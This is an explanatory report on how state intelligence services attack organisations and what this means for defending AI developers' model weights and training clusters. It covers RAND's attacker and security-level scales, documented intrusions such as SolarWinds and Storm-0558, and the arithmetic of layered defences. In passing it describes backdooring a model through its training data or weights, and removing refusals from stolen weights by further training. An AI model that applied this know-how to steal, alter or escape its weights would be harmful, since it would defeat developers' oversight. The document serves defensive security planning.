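# State hacking capabilities and the defence of AI training infrastructure

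## What has to be protected, and against whom?

Companies that develop advanced AI models hold assets that foreign intelligence services have reason to want, and some of those services have broken into organisations that spend heavily on security. The asset that attracts most attention is the model weights. A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large mathematical function, and the weights are the numbers in it that training adjusts, over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, until the output becomes useful. The weights hold the abilities that the model gained in training, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

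Weights take up a lot of space because there are so many of them. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, so anyone can check their size. The model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Moonshot stores most of them at about four bits, and the chip maker AMD (2026) put the resulting file at about 1.56 terabytes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the size of their leading models, but *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the US research organisation RAND (2024), cited an estimate that already placed OpenAI's GPT-4 in the terabytes.

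Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of developing it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and it listed only two things that the thief would still need. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The other is the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. Computing power is therefore the main obstacle, but running a single copy takes relatively little of it. AMD ran Kimi K3 on one server with eight chips, though serving millions of users would take far more.

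Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid most of the developer's safeguards against misuse. The developer looks for misuse on its own servers, where it can block a request or close an account, but it can't do this for a copy on someone else's machine. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can weaken those refusals with further training. The commercial loss is also hard to undo. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, notes that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost.

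### Inside a development environment

The development environment is the computers, networks, software, buildings and people that a company uses to train and study its models and run them internally. The training cluster is at its centre, with thousands of chips in one or more data centres, joined by a fast network so that they can all work on the same model. The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights at that moment, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work. A long training run leaves many checkpoints in storage, and the late ones are worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

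Researchers load checkpoints onto other machines to test them, train them further or examine their inner workings. Staff also use new models to write code and run experiments, often before release. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against states, lists the work that needs direct access to weights: training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning, and interpretability (studying what happens inside the model). Restricting access to the weights is difficult because these tasks make up a large share of an AI company's daily work.

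A company has to protect more than the machines that hold its weights. Its code repositories contain the training software, and its offices contain laptops, whiteboards and conversations. Suppliers provide its chips, data-centre space, cleaning staff and a great deal of open-source software. RAND also counts two places outside the development environment where weights need protection: the public service that customers use and the premises of any outside organisation that runs its own copy.

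OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed after a security incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused model inference for research-cluster jobs that let models execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed those jobs one by one. It removed shared services that it considered potentially vulnerable and cut back standing privileges (access rights that stay active even when nobody needs them). It also added controls meant to keep one compromised job from opening a path by itself to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI gives too little detail for an outsider to judge the result, but the changes suggest that its research clusters had been more connected and less restricted than the company now thinks wise.

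### What an attacker may want

An attacker who breaks into AI training infrastructure may want to steal model weights or algorithmic secrets, alter a model, or stop its training.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how used to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its report on weights, includes in this category new architectures, ways of cleaning data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it more cheaply. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Much of that progress was public, including the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The estimate is therefore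 better evidence of what algorithms are worth than of what a spy would gain.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief one working model immediately, while stealing methods helps them build better models for years, provided they also have the chips, data and engineers to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. Methods are also harder to guard, because a thief has to move several terabytes of weights over a network or on a drive, whereas a good idea may take only a few sentences to pass on in conversation.

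An attacker who can change the training data, the code or the weights could alter the model, either by planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates) or by making the model worse in ways that are hard to notice. A cruder attack would stop the training, for example by destroying checkpoints or disabling the cluster's power supply. A state that fears a rival's lead might consider a delay of some months worth the effort.

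Security engineers sort these aims under three headings: confidentiality (theft), integrity (alteration) and availability (interruption). Thiergart and colleagues try to protect all three. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft of weights, so a system that rates highly on its scale may still be vulnerable to sabotage, although many of the same defences help against both.

### How an intrusion unfolds

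Most intrusions pass through a few stages, beginning with entry. The intruder may trick an employee into giving up a password, or exploit a flaw in the target's software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, so the target cannot protect itself by installing updates. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder reaches the target through its suppliers' software, hardware or services. Entry can also be mundane. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years.

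The first machine an intruder controls rarely holds anything valuable, so the intruder next collects more passwords and permissions and moves from system to system towards the target. The intruder also seeks persistence, typically with an implant, which is hidden software or hardware that gives lasting access even after the victim restarts a machine or changes a password. The last stage of a theft is exfiltration, moving the data out of the victim's systems, which is slow and fairly conspicuous for a multi-terabyte file but quick and inconspicuous for a page of notes.

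Some attacks skip stages. An insider, a person who misuses legitimate access by choice, for pay or under pressure, starts with the access an outside hacker is trying to gain. A side channel leaks information through physical effects such as timing, power use or radio emissions, and can reveal secrets to someone who never logs in. Defenders of very sensitive systems often rely on an air gap, meaning that the protected system has no network connection to the outside world. An air gap removes the easiest routes in and out, but people, equipment and removable drives still have to cross it.

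### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

A company that wants to keep out amateur hackers needs different defences from one that wants to keep out a major intelligence service. RAND's 2024 report aimed to give developers and governments a common way to describe that difference. It sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class covers operations up to roughly the strength given in its definition.

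| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
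| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
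| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades; the same state help | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The step from OC4 to OC5 matters most for AI developers. OC4 covers routine operations. RAND says the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 of these a year, so a developer could face one without being any state's top priority. OC5 covers the rare cases in which a state wants something badly enough to commit far more resources, with ceilings of ten times as many people and 100 times as much money. The staff may also know methods that no defender has seen. The budgets understate what a state can do because they cover only the specific operation, and a state that already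 has the tools and access pays much less for each new use.

These numbers are definitions. RAND did not derive them from the accounts of any particular service, and they do not show that anyone has spent $1 billion on breaking into an AI company.

The second scale describes the defender, using five cumulative security levels from SL1 to SL5. RAND defines each level by the class of operation it should be able to thwart, and gives each a benchmark listing the measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum.

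| Level | What the system should achieve | Some of the measures in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Central control of weight storage, interfaces that make copying harder, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
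| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing (hardware that shields data in use even from the machine's operator), four layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, protection equivalent to that for highly classified US secrets, eight layers |

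RAND uses the word "likely" in defining SL1 to SL4, but defines SL5 more weakly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. A developer could meet that definition and still lose its weights to a determined state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. "Likely" is also imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, points out that RAND attached no probability to the word, so two careful assessors could place the same company on different levels.

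RAND built the scales mainly from interviews with experts, supported by published literature. It interviewed 32 experts according to its method chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion, including six government specialists in information security, six prominent people from the security industry and 14 senior staff of leading AI companies. The experts also helped to score how feasible 38 attack methods were for each class of attacker, and RAND used the scores to decide which defences belonged at each level. RAND did not test the levels by attacking real systems. It presents them as benchmarks to inform a security team's decisions and does not claim that they are a complete standard.

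The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about fundamentals at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lower levels therefore rest on fairly settled professional opinion, while SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed guesses about opponents who work in secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

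The scales also mostly assume a foreign state that works covertly. RAND warns that model weights are significantly harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home.

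## What have state intelligence services been shown to do?

RAND based its description of the strongest attackers largely on private conversations with experts. Public evidence allows a partial check, because security companies, journalists, prosecutors and leakers have exposed many state operations in detail since 2010. Their accounts usually establish what happened more firmly than who was responsible. The strongest evidence of responsibility is a service's own leaked files, followed by court filings that describe seized equipment or name people. Many attributions consist of little more than a government's statement.

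### Crossing an air gap

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control computers had no connection to the internet. It spread on removable drives, exploited four Windows zero-days and was digitally signed with certificates stolen from two hardware companies. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

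A Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet in June 2010, and the US company Symantec later identified a version that was circulating in 2007. The New York Times reported in 2012, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had built it. Neither government has confirmed this.

Stuxnet proves that a state can get software across an air gap. It is weaker evidence that a state can steal data from behind one, because it could do its damage without sending anything back. More relevant to theft is a leaked catalogue of US National Security Agency (NSA) equipment, which the German magazine Der Spiegel published in 2013. It lists USB connectors with hidden radios, at about $20,000 each, that could carry data out of an isolated computer. There is no public evidence that such a device has moved terabytes.

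### Chaining unknown flaws

In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed odd traffic on its office Wi-Fi and found that attackers had been spying on its employees through their iPhones, in a campaign it named Operation Triangulation. An invisible message started the infection without any action by the user, and the attackers then used four zero-days in sequence to take control of the phone. One of the zero-days relied on an undocumented hardware feature of Apple's chips that Apple's own software did not appear to use. Kaspersky's researchers could not explain how the attackers had learned of the feature. The oldest traces dated from 2019, so Kaspersky, whose business includes detecting such attacks, had missed the campaign for about four years.

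Kaspersky did not say who was responsible for the attack. On the day Kaspersky announced it, Russia's security service, the FSB, accused the NSA and said Apple had cooperated. The FSB published no technical evidence, and Apple denied ever helping a government build a backdoor. The skill involved suggests a state, but does not identify which one. The case is much stronger evidence of capability than of who was responsible, because Kaspersky published its technical analysis and Apple fixed the flaws.

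### Entering through a supplier

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software that large organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders had broken into its systems by September 2019, and they added a backdoor to updates that about 18,000 customers installed from March 2020. They then selected about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies for further intrusion. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. In April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, with high confidence, and Britain agreed. Russia denied it, and neither government published much of its evidence.

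The intruders followed up on fewer than one in a hundred of the organisations they could have entered. An intelligence service that controls a common supplier can break into the supplier's customers first and decide later which ones to pursue. Careful customers install a malicious update from that supplier at least as promptly as everyone else.

A backdoor in XZ Utils, a small data-compression package included in most versions of Linux, nearly gave someone even wider access. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for more than two years, became one of its maintainers and released a version containing the hidden backdoor in February 2024. About five weeks later, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few machines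 in real use. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. Many researchers suspect a state because of the patience involved, but no public evidence ties the work to any intelligence service.

### Stealing a master key

In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, gives an unusually full official account. The group had obtained a signing key, the secret number that Microsoft's systems use to prove a login is genuine, so it could forge logins. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work for business accounts too, which gave the group access to essentially any mailbox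 on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The group was in some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed, through an alert it had built on a log available only to customers with a premium licence. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity that triggered it could have passed for normal use. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But that year it stopped replacing its consumer keys altogether, after the manual process led to a major outage. The Board called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.

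Microsoft examined 46 explanations for the theft of the key, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break its encryption. Nine months later it still did not know how or when the theft had happened. It suspected a link to a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group entered its corporate network through the compromised device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought, but it had no specific evidence. The Board also left open whether the group had taken other keys.

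Microsoft described the group as based in China, and the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged the campaign consistent with the work of a sophisticated state. Google linked Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, to at least one entity tied to the group. Beijing rejected the accusation. Many of the Cyber Safety Review Board's sources are anonymous, so its account of who was responsible is harder for outsiders to check than its account of Microsoft's failings.

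### Remaining for years

CISA (2024) and partner agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept footholds in some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. The group relied on valid accounts and administrative tools already on the victims' systems, which left little malicious software for a scanner to find. US officials believe the group wants to be able to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. China denies this, and in 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center called Volt Typhoon an American invention.

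Newer findings suggest that the group has better tools than that account implied. In October 2026 researchers at the US telecoms company Lumen described a relay network they named Silent Train, which Volt Typhoon had begun building before December 2023. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026), it consisted of short-lived chains of hijacked home routers and business equipment. The group used some devices for a single session and then restored them to their original state. Through these chains it exploited zero-days in products from at least four companies. The products control whole networks from one place, so the intruders did not need to move from machine to machine. In several cases they also erased or altered the logs.

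Salt Typhoon, another group that US agencies link to China, targeted telecoms companies, including nine in the United States, and took call records and intercepted audio, according to US officials. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an August 2025 advisory from the NSA and other agencies in 13 countries, dates activity overlapping with Salt Typhoon's to at least 2021. It ties that activity to three Chinese companies that serve the army and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. An FBI official said that month that the campaign had hit at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση που στόχευσε τις τηλεπικοινωνίες απειλεί πλέον 80 χώρες* (2025). He blamed the number of victims partly on the Chinese companies' freedom to choose their own targets.

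Salt Typhoon achieved this without exceptional tools. The agencies had seen it exploit publicly known flaws with considerable success but had not seen it use any zero-days. In February 2026 Michael Machtinger of the FBI also blamed basic weaknesses and said that the threat was continuing, according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* reports that the group spent almost a year in the US National Guard's networks. CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* describes a report that CISA commissioned in 2022 and then withheld for four years. The report found that attackers could compromise the country's phone networks from anywhere in the world.

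The agencies published addresses and technical traces that network owners can look for, so others can check much of their account of the intrusions. Outsiders have less evidence with which to judge the link to Chinese intelligence. The Chinese newspaper Global Times dismissed a congressional report prompted by the case as politicised and technically unsupported, according to ComplexDiscovery.

### Hacking as an organised industry

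Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, show how routine this work is. According to budget papers among them, reported by the Washington Post, US agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. An NSA programme called GENIE had implants in 68,975 machines that year, but its 1,870 staff could make full use of only 8,448 of them. Other documents describe an operation in which the NSA reached the headquarters network of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and obtained source code, which is close to what an AI developer has to fear from a foreign service.

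The NSA and the CIA have themselves lost secrets. In August 2016 an unidentified group, the Shadow Brokers, began publishing NSA hacking tools. The Intercept, a US news site, found a code string from the tools in an unpublished Snowden document, which is good evidence that they were genuine. One tool exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. Within three months of its publication, the tool was used in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. Western governments attribute them to North Korea and Russia respectively.

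The CIA's loss was larger. WikiLeaks began publishing the agency's hacking tools in March 2017 under the name Vault 7, and a former CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, is serving 40 years in prison largely for the leak. The CIA's internal review estimated that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data was taken. The upper figure is more than 20 times the size of Kimi K3's published weights. According to the review, the agency might never have noticed the loss if a foreign state had taken the data without publishing it.

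China relies heavily on contractors. In February 2024 someone posted online several hundred internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign governments for Chinese security agencies. US prosecutors charged eight of its employees in 2025 and said it was paid between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* found a similar mix of ordinary business and state hacking in the companies linked to the Salt Typhoon campaign.

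A more capable contractor came to light in August 2026, when the NSA and FBI publicly warned about a group called QTFY (NSA, 2026). The group worked for a Nanjing company whose customers included the Ministry of State Security and the army, according to Justice Department statements in Security Affairs' *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure*. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, which draws on an unsealed FBI affidavit, reports that in September 2024 the group used several zero-days to enter three US national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and a maker of security devices. Its scanning system held more than 200 exploits (methods of using a flaw) and processed over two million scanning and attack tasks on one day in 2024. The group was active for more than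 eight years, and the FBI had been investigating it since at least 2019.

Chinese law also gives the state early knowledge of software flaws. Since September 2021, companies that sell network products in China have had to report any flaw in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it, often before a fix exists. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traced these reports to a body under the Ministry of State Security. The rule also has a defensive purpose, and the public evidence does not show how many of the reported flaws Chinese hackers have then used. The United States has no equivalent reporting requirement, but after an internal review its agencies may keep secret the flaws they find or buy.

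### China's accusations against the NSA

China has published detailed accusations of its own. In 2022 its virus response centre and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of using 41 tools to break into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They cited the tools' similarities to ones the Shadow Brokers had released, and activity that followed American working hours and holidays. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees whom they blamed for attacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had spent more than a year inside the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time, after spying on staff through their phones in 2022.

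Western companies use the same kinds of clue to identify Chinese groups, so these reports should also count as evidence, though they are not conclusive. Anyone could copy the tools once the Shadow Brokers had published them, and a careful intruder can imitate another country's working hours. Outsiders have also had little chance to examine the affected machines. Still, Snowden's documents make it very hard to doubt the general charge that the NSA breaks into important Chinese institutions.

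### How large are the programmes?

The usual figures for the size of state hacking programmes come from very different kinds of source, and RAND collects several of them.

| Figure | Origin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 231 US operations in 2011 | Leaked budget papers | One old year, with no indication of how much effort each operation took |
| At least $3.7 billion for US military cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training | Defence Department budget | Includes defensive work and leaves out the intelligence agencies' secret budgets |
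| More than 175,000 Chinese hackers | Implied by a remark of the then FBI director | A ratio to the FBI's own cyber staff, not a count |
| $400 million to $800 million a year for North Korea | An alleged 10% to 20% of the military budget | Both the share and the total are uncertain |

The figure of 175,000 Chinese hackers gets the most attention and is probably the least useful. The FBI director, Christopher Wray, said that Chinese hackers would outnumber his cyber staff by at least 50 to one, which gives 175,000 only if the FBI has 3,500 such staff. The figure also doesn't measure skill. GENIE ran tens of thousands of implants with fewer than 2,000 people, and RAND's OC5 class allows 1,000 people for one operation. A service at that level is more likely to be limited by the number of experts it can spare than by its total headcount.

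Detected zero-days are easier to count. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), recorded 90 that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Almost half affected business technology. Google attributed at least ten to Chinese espionage groups and none to North Korea, which had used five the year before. Governments that could not build such capabilities themselves can buy spyware from commercial surveillance vendors, and in 2025 Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to these vendors than to states' own espionage groups.

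Charrier and colleagues also describe a Chinese campaign in 2025 that may have taken source code and development documents from technology companies to find new zero-days in those companies' products. They warn that their count covers only flaws that somebody has detected and disclosed. It probably misses many flaws in routers and security appliances, which rarely run monitoring software.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND report, gives a rare view of undetected exploits. It studies 207 exploits that a private research group gathered between 2002 and 2016, and treats the collection as a stand-in for a state's. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws. Over 70% of the exploits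 took the group a month or less to develop, and it had bought only 4% of the flaws from others.

Other people in the trade doubt that zero-days last so long. An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* put the average at about a year and the maximum at three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection is small and may be unusual, and that public disclosures don't reliably show how often a rival service finds the same flaw in secret. Ablon accepts that the results apply only to similar collections. The data also end in 2016, long before AI models began finding software flaws in large numbers. The figures make it plausible that a state keeps a working stock of zero-days for years, but they are not a sound basis for predicting how long a zero-day will last today.

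### How the main countries compare

More is publicly known about US hacking than any other country's, mainly because of leaks. The leaked documents show custom hardware, very large numbers of implants and access to foreign technology companies, but most of them are more than ten years old. The United States' closest allies have some of the same capabilities. According to documents leaked by Snowden, Britain's GCHQ carried out a long intrusion into Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecoms company, so Salt Typhoon's choice of target seems less unusual. No comparable leak has exposed the core of a Chinese or Russian service, so the documents can't establish that the United States is ahead of China or Russia.

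China stands out for the volume of its operations and the time its groups spend inside networks. The technical quality varies widely, from the known flaws that Salt Typhoon exploited to the zero-days that Volt Typhoon and QTFY used. Russia has fewer documented campaigns on that scale, but in the SolarWinds campaign the SVR was as patient and selective as any group on record. The SVR also got into Microsoft's corporate email and source code in an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. Russian military intelligence also uses cruder methods. One of its units hijacked home and office routers to redirect internet traffic, and the Justice Department disrupted that network in 2026.

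Israel is a much smaller country, but it reportedly had a role in Stuxnet, and it has also gone well beyond hacking. Israeli intelligence used front companies to sell pagers to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and thousands of the devices exploded in September 2024. The Israeli prime minister later acknowledged that he had approved the attack. Israeli firms also helped create the market for commercial spyware.

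North Korea's hackers mostly steal money. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The thieves first compromised a supplier of Bybit's wallet software. Iran's known operations are more often disruptive than technically advanced. In TechTarget's *News brief*, US agencies describe Iranian hackers attacking industrial controllers that American water and energy operators had left exposed to the internet. Neither country is publicly known to have done anything like Operation Triangulation, but the Bybit theft suggests that an AI developer with one weak supplier should not dismiss them.

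### What the hidden operations might change

Nearly every case above became public because secrecy failed, for example when an employee leaked files, an alert went off or an engineer investigated a half-second delay. Operations that remain hidden are presumably better on average, since poor technique makes discovery more likely. RAND's experts rated eight of its 38 attack methods as probably feasible for state operations (OC4 or OC5) but not for less capable attackers. In a few cases, they had to rely on testimony because no public example existed.

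Delays in discovery distort the record further. Operation Triangulation ran for about four years before it was discovered, and some of Volt Typhoon's footholds lasted at least five, so much of what services began after 2022 would not yet be visible. Averages drawn from known cases leave out intrusions that are still running. Ablon could correct for this with zero-days because the private group's collection included flaws that were still secret, which standard survival statistics can take into account, but nobody outside the services has such a list for intrusions.

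The record is also uneven between countries. A security company mostly sees its own customers' networks, and large Western companies have few customers in Russian or Chinese ministries. A Russian company found Operation Triangulation. Western reports will therefore tend to show more Chinese and Russian hacking than American hacking, whatever the true proportions are.

Secrecy can also lead observers to exaggerate state capabilities. Officials who want bigger budgets and companies that sell defences both gain from a frightening account, and outsiders cannot refute the claim that "the real capabilities are classified". Victims also have an incentive to exaggerate, because losing to a brilliant opponent is less embarrassing than losing to a known flaw. The Board could establish that Storm-0558 used an old key that Microsoft should have retired, but without that finding the breach might have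 been attributed to code-breaking computers. RAND's experts disagreed most about the methods with the least public evidence, such as side channels and large private stocks of zero-days.

It seems reasonable to treat the known cases as a minimum. A developer should assume that several states can do what the record shows. Claims that go beyond the record deserve more belief when they have stronger support, such as a laboratory demonstration or independent witnesses. The fact that such an operation would be secret is not enough reason to believe them.

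Cost estimates based on a single attack are also misleading. RAND gives the example of an exploit for Google's Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A criminal group planning one theft has to recover the whole sum from it, while a service that uses the same exploit in 50 operations spends $10,000 on each and needs little more than its operators' time to add another target. Contractors spread the expense further. Lumen describes how QTFY's shared scanning and relay systems let Chinese operators work more efficiently. Bloomberg Law's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) quotes an international advisory from April 2026 that called such relay networks "low-cost, low-risk, deniable".

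Reusing tools does risk exposing them. When Kaspersky caught Operation Triangulation, the attackers lost four zero-days and a hardware secret at once. If a set of tools would cost $5 million to replace and each use carried a 2% chance of discovery, the expected loss per operation would be $100,000, ten times the share of the exploit's price in the example above. Services therefore have a reason to save their best tools for targets they can't break into by simpler methods. This fits Machtinger's observation that foreign agencies do use zero-days against well-defended systems, although the FBI mostly sees easier methods. It also means that a developer that is good at detecting intrusions is more expensive to attack, even if it cannot keep every intruder out.

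## Why are AI development environments hard to defend against states?

A state that wants a developer's model weights can attack in many ways, and the developer has to defend against all of them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report behind the OC and SL scales, lists 38 attack methods in nine categories. Five categories cover hacking in the usual sense: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, going around that system, and attacking AI software or models. The other four are supply-chain attacks, unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, for example), physical entry, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted employees. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations.

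### How RAND scored the methods

RAND scores the feasibility of attacks from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The score also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

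The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only SL1 defences, plus whatever specific defence the method is meant to defeat. Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) have more than an 80% chance of success with two of the 38 methods, standard state operations (OC4) with nine, and top-priority state operations (OC5) with 20. These odds should be lower against a developer with better security.

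RAND treats any score above 1 as feasible. In its text, it counts eight methods that are feasible for OC4 or OC5 but not for anyone weaker, although nine rows in its table of scores meet that test.

| Method | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors planted in the products or standards that control access | 2 | 2 |
| Model extraction (working out the weights from a model's answers) | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels | 2 | 3 |
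| Getting past locks, badges and other controls on entry | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating the physical protection built into hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 |
| Getting an agent hired | 3 | 5 |
| Using leverage over the company as a whole | 3 | 5 |

Six of the nine involve physical access or pressure on people and organisations. A security team that has only dealt with criminals has had little reason to prepare for these six, and better software would not help much against them.

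The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers. Their answers varied much more on physical entry, suppliers and human intelligence, which is where most of the state-only methods fall. The scores in the table are therefore among the least certain in the catalogue. Most experts agreed that nobody could yet judge how feasible attacks specific to AI were. They also generally agreed that insiders were a major risk. RAND suspects its scores are too low overall, since states probably have methods that its experts had never heard of.

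### The arithmetic of routes and layers

RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. Simple arithmetic shows why. The probabilities in this part are illustrative and do not estimate any real company's risk.

Suppose an attacker has 20 independent routes to the weights and each works 10% of the time. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the attacker gets in about 88% of the time. If the defender closes ten routes, the attacker still gets in about 65% of the time. Real routes are not fully independent, because a good monitoring team makes all of them harder at once, so the true figure could be lower. But the calculation shows why RAND's advice for SL3 concentrates on removing routes altogether, such as by cutting the number of people and programs that can reach the weights.

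The defender can also put several barriers on every route, as RAND's benchmarks require from SL3 upwards. The table shows how much extra independent layers could lower an attacker's chance of getting through, assuming the attacker gets past each layer half the time. RAND did not use a formula to choose the number of layers.

| Layers | Gets through all of them in one attempt | Succeeds at least once in ten attempts | One attempt, with a 10% chance of a flaw shared by every layer |
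|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 25% | 94% | 33% |
| 4 (SL4) | 6% | 48% | 16% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.4% | 4% | 10% |

Several mediocre layers make a strong defence if they are independent, and a defender who expects repeated attempts needs more of them. The last column assumes a 10% chance that one flaw opens every layer, which keeps the attacker's chance of success at 10% or higher however many layers the defender adds. Storm-0558's stolen signing key was a flaw of this kind, because it worked regardless of how strong a mailbox owner's password was. Eight security products that all trust the same login system may protect little better than one layer.

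### Networks too busy to inspect

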